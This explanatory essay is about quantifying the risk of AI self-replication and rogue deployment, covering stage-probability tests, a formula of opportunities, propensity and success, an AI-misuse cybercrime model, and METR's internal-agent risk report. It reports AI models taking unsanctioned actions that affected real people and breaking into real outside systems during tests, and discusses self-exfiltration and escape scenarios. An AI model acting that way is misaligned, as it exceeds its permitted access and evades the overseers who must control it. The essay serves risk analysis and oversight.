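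None of the replication tests described above meets this standard, and possibly no published study does. RepliBench has stage scores but no complete runs. Anthropic's study has both, but they come from different models and hardware.

The Fudan study comes closest, because the researchers divided the process into milestones and recorded how many each system reached. But they took these milestone scores from the same runs as the overall success rates. If we multiply the share of runs that passed the first milestone by the share of those that passed the second, and so on, the exact rule guarantees that the product equals the overall success rate, whatever the systems did. To test the shortcut, the researchers would have had to start some trials partway through the process.

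Pan and colleagues also report the milestones as averages, which don't show how the stages are linked. A system that averages six of eight milestones might complete all eight in three-quarters of its runs and none in the rest, or it might complete six in every run and never finish.

An evaluator could safely run a fair test in an isolated network with artificial weaknesses, because the test would check the multiplication, not measure the danger. Stage scores near 50% would make a better test than scores near 100%, where the product must be close to the overall success rate however the stages are related. The estimates that matter most for safety involve much lower stage probabilities, and checking those would take thousands of full runs.

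## From a capability score to the risk of a real event

Suppose a fair test shows that multiplying the stage probabilities gives the correct success rate, and that a system trying to replicate on a certain kind of network succeeds 6.25% of the time. To estimate how many attempts will succeed next year, a government would also need to know how often systems will be in a position to try and how likely they would then be to try.

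A simple formula combines the three numbers:

expected successes per year = opportunities × chance of trying × chance of success

An opportunity is an occasion when a system has enough access and freedom to make an attempt. The system's propensity is the chance that it tries when it has one. Stage tests are supposed to measure the chance that an attempt succeeds.

An invented case has 10,000 independent opportunities a year, a propensity of 1 in 1,000 and a 6.25% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.625 a year, and the chance of at least one during the year is about 46%. With the same capability score but a propensity of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one is about 0.6%.

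Deliberate releases need a separate calculation that replaces the system's propensity to replicate with the number of people willing and able to release a replicating agent. Such a person can instruct the system to replicate, or retrain it until it complies.

The analyst multiplies the number of successes by the average harm per success to get expected harm, and a few extreme cases can dominate that average. If 99 of 100 hypothetical escapes cost $10,000 each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $10 million. An analyst who used the typical cost of $10,000 instead would underestimate expected harm by a factor of about a thousand.

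Defenders affect several factors at once, since they can remove opportunities, make attempts fail and limit the damage from successes, so it is easy to count a defence twice. If a persistence score of 10% comes from a test in which people hunted for the copy, multiplying it by another 10% for "nobody notices" counts their effect twice.

### How often a system would try

Evaluators can measure propensity only in particular settings, and the results vary widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives figures for the AISI test in which agents acted against real people and systems. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took unsanctioned actions that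 affected real people or organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could be from about 10% to 36%.

A much larger search gave a far lower rate, about one in 120 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for more and found none as severe.

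However, most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar, since they included many tests unrelated to hacking. An earlier scan covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. It found three of the four incidents, a rate of 1 in 47,000. The three rates don't contradict one another, because they involve different models, tasks and standards for what counts as misbehaviour. But an analyst who wanted "the propensity to misbehave" could take 21%, 1 in 47,000 or 1 in 120 million from the same company's publications.

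None of these rates measures a propensity to replicate, and it is unclear how they would carry over to ordinary use. In the four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model might be more willing to break into a computer it has been told is simulated. If so, the test rate would be too high for a setting without that instruction. The misconfiguration also created the opportunity for the incidents, and it would be hard to forecast how often such mistakes will happen.

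### When the factors affect one another

Multiplying the average value of each factor has the same problem as multiplying separate stage scores. Suppose 10% of networks are unmonitored, and a hypothetical agent succeeds 50% of the time on those and 1% of the time on the rest. Its average chance of success is 5.9%. If it attempts one network in ten, chosen at random, it succeeds on about 0.6% of all networks. If it can recognise the unmonitored networks and attempts only those, it still attempts one in ten but succeeds on 5% of all networks. The average propensity and average capability are the same in both cases, but the second produces more than eight times as many successes.

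A more capable system may choose better targets as well as succeed more often when it tries. A person choosing a model to release would also prefer one that works.

Events early in a year can change the risk for the rest of it. After one successful escape, defenders would probably close the route it used, which would lower the next attempt's chance of success, but publicity might also give other people the idea. Harm also depends on how long a copy persists, because one that stays hidden for months has more time to do damage than one deleted on the first day.

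### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

The most developed published model that multiplies factors like these is about criminals and spies who use AI, not AI systems acting by themselves. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built it in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states.
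2. For each scenario they multiplied four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The result is an expected loss in dollars per year.
3. They estimated a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using threat reports, case studies and a review by an expert.
4. They picked two benchmarks to stand for an AI system's ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
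5. They estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. They combined the estimates by drawing a large number of random samples.

To estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, the team split each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 kinds of steps attackers take. They dropped any step whose failure would not defeat the attack, to avoid padding the list with unnecessary stages. When a step can be done in several ways, they modelled attackers who can try them all separately from those who must commit to one.

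The team also took care not to count the same failure twice. If an attack couldn't begin without some preparation, they sometimes gave that preparation a 100% chance of success and accounted for failures at it by lowering the number of attempts.

Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the steps of the attack and to factors such as the number of attackers. The network therefore explicitly includes one common cause, the ability of the AI, which can both raise the chance of success and attract more attackers.

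Murray and colleagues multiplied conditional probabilities for the steps of an attack, but simplified the exact rule by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, rather than at all earlier ones. This makes no difference if an attack stops at its first failure, because success at one step then implies success at every earlier step. But an expert who pictures only the previous step going well will tend to answer too low. In the earlier example of a system equally likely to be strong (90% at each of four stages) or weak (10%), conditioning on only the previous stage gives 28% for the whole chain, which is below the correct 33% but much closer than the 6.25% from ignoring dependence.

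The experts' estimates came from a modified Delphi study. In a traditional Delphi study, participants make estimates separately, learn how others reasoned and then estimate again, all while remaining anonymous to one another. Here, they also met in an online workshop between the two rounds. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, yet each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate came with lowest and highest plausible values and a level of confidence.

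For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five fictional experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk by far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

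### How the model handles uncertainty

The team turned each expert's range into a probability distribution. In each random sample, they drew every factor from the same expert, which matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Suppose one expert predicts 100 attacks with a 10% success rate and another predicts 10 attacks with a 1% rate. The first expects 10 successes and the second expects 0.1, for an average of about 5. Averaging each factor before multiplying gives 55 attacks with a 5.5% success rate, or about 3 successes.

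The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline, even though better AI should have raised it, and seems to have overlooked the baseline. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the total, so knowing the chance of success precisely, for instance, would leave the total nearly as uncertain.

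With the best AI available in late 2025, calculated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in the other two. Murray and colleagues suspect that the two decreases are partly an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so removed rare but very large values from the average. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

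### What is missing for rogue AI

An analyst could borrow this structure for autonomous replication, but would have trouble filling it in.

| Factor | Source in the cybercrime model | Counterpart for rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Threat reports and expert estimates | No count of systems that would try if they could |
| Attempts per year | The same | No established rate of spontaneous attempts |
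| Chance of success | Past attacks, adjusted for benchmark scores | Stage scores and a few full runs on easy targets |
| Harm per success | Past losses | No comparable record of losses |

Even for ordinary crime, the success rate of any one step is hard to find, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. But Murray and colleagues could draw on decades of crime for a baseline, then ask how much AI multiplies it. This approach doesn't work for a replicating AI, because the risk without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

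The cybercrime model also leaves out an AI system's propensity. It assumes that attackers can use all of the system's abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by modifying a model they have downloaded. The cybercrime model therefore fits a case where a person releases a replicator on purpose better than a case where a replicator escapes unprompted.

### Means, motive and opportunity inside AI companies

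METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* takes a different approach for AI agents that companies use internally. It assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This differs from autonomous replication because the agents could stay on the company's own computers and never copy any weights, but the two risks can be divided into the same parts. The report sorts its evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite safeguards).

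Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them.

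METR states this conclusion in words and does not multiply the three parts into a probability. The second half doesn't need one, because without the means, a highly robust deployment is very unlikely however strong the motive. AISI uses the same logic in RepliBench when it infers inability from a failed component. The first half is harder to use, because "plausibly" rules out dismissing the risk but doesn't indicate whether to expect a rogue deployment once a year or once a century. METR also expected the agents to be able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust within months, so the reassurance in the second half probably won't hold for long.

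METR's independence was also limited. Any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing the withdrawal, and could redact information about itself, though none had a right to approve the final report.

METR reached a similar position on Anthropic in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked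 only for minor changes.

If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, the other factors do little to lower the estimate. A cautious analyst who couldn't show that either propensity or opportunity was small would have to set both near 100%. The upper limit on risk would then rise with every improvement in capability.

A model's record in public use provides another kind of evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record reflects the combined effect of propensity, opportunity, defences and capability, so using it doesn't require multiplying stage probabilities. But it provides little evidence about the next model, or about events too rare to show up in a few weeks.

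### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Companies have to turn assessments like these into decisions, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two kinds of threshold they can use. A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a company must take extra safety measures. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, had one for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

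Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds better in principle, because risk is what people care about. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. But nobody could estimate AI risk reliably, and a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

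Setting a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk means running the calculation backwards. Suppose regulators would accept an average of one successful escape per 1,000 years, and models have 10,000 opportunities to escape each year. If the propensity, or the chance that a model attempts escape at each opportunity, is 1 in 1,000, there will be an average of ten attempts a year, and the chance of success per attempt must be no higher than 1 in 10,000. If the propensity is 1 in 100,000, a 1% chance of success would meet the same limit. The right capability threshold differs a hundredfold between these invented cases because it depends on the propensity, which nobody has measured.

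A system can also cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about AI that speeds up AI research, not about replication, but it gives an example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning should come before the risk is high, so crossing the threshold does not measure the risk.

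### How companies decide

Replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards at Anthropic or holds up releases at OpenAI, but Anthropic still considers it when assessing overall risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model gets its weights out and runs without control. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and that harm from such undetected misalignment, if it exists, is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

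The argument is structured roughly like a product of probabilities, with one claim about how likely a problem is and another about whether people would stop it. But both are expressed in words rather than numbers, and the conclusion is a judgement about all the evidence, not a product of stage scores. In another of its reports, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This usefully gives the direction of change, but one reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million.

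The effect of a risk estimate also depends on what the company has promised to do with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under a flexible policy, a better risk estimate informs the company's judgement but doesn't oblige it to slow down or stop.

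### Are rough numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues make a good case for publishing numbers even when they are poor. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may never find out that they disagree. If they write down every factor, they might see that they agree about capability but differ a hundredfold on the number of attempts, and then they know what to investigate. Numbers also let people compare the value of different defences. Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to quantitative assessment for similar reasons.

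Some comparisons remain valid even when the expected number of escapes is very uncertain. If a measure halves the number of opportunities to escape and changes nothing else, it halves the expected number of escapes, whether that number is one a year or one in a million years. A company choosing between two measures may therefore need to know only their relative effects. This argument weakens if the factors are linked, for instance if the measure removes only opportunities that a system would never have used.

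The argument against calculating a figure is that it looks more precise than its inputs. Suppose an analyst is unsure of each of four factors by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction. If they all lean the same way, it could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. Experts' errors often share a direction, so the factor of 100 may understate the uncertainty. Reporting "0.6% per year" from such a calculation without the range gives a false impression of how much is known.

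A product of many factors is also easy to manipulate. An analyst who lowers each of six factors by a fifth, which few reviewers would notice, lowers the total by 74%. Koessler and colleagues worry about artificially low estimates, and this concern is greater for models with many inputs. Publishing every input helps only if somebody outside the company has the time and information to check them.

Verbal judgements have the same problems, because a company can change "moderate" to "low" even more easily than it can adjust a number, and critics have less to examine. That favours publishing the factors, their ranges and the reasons for them, but not using the combined probability in any rule that automatically permits a release below some limit.
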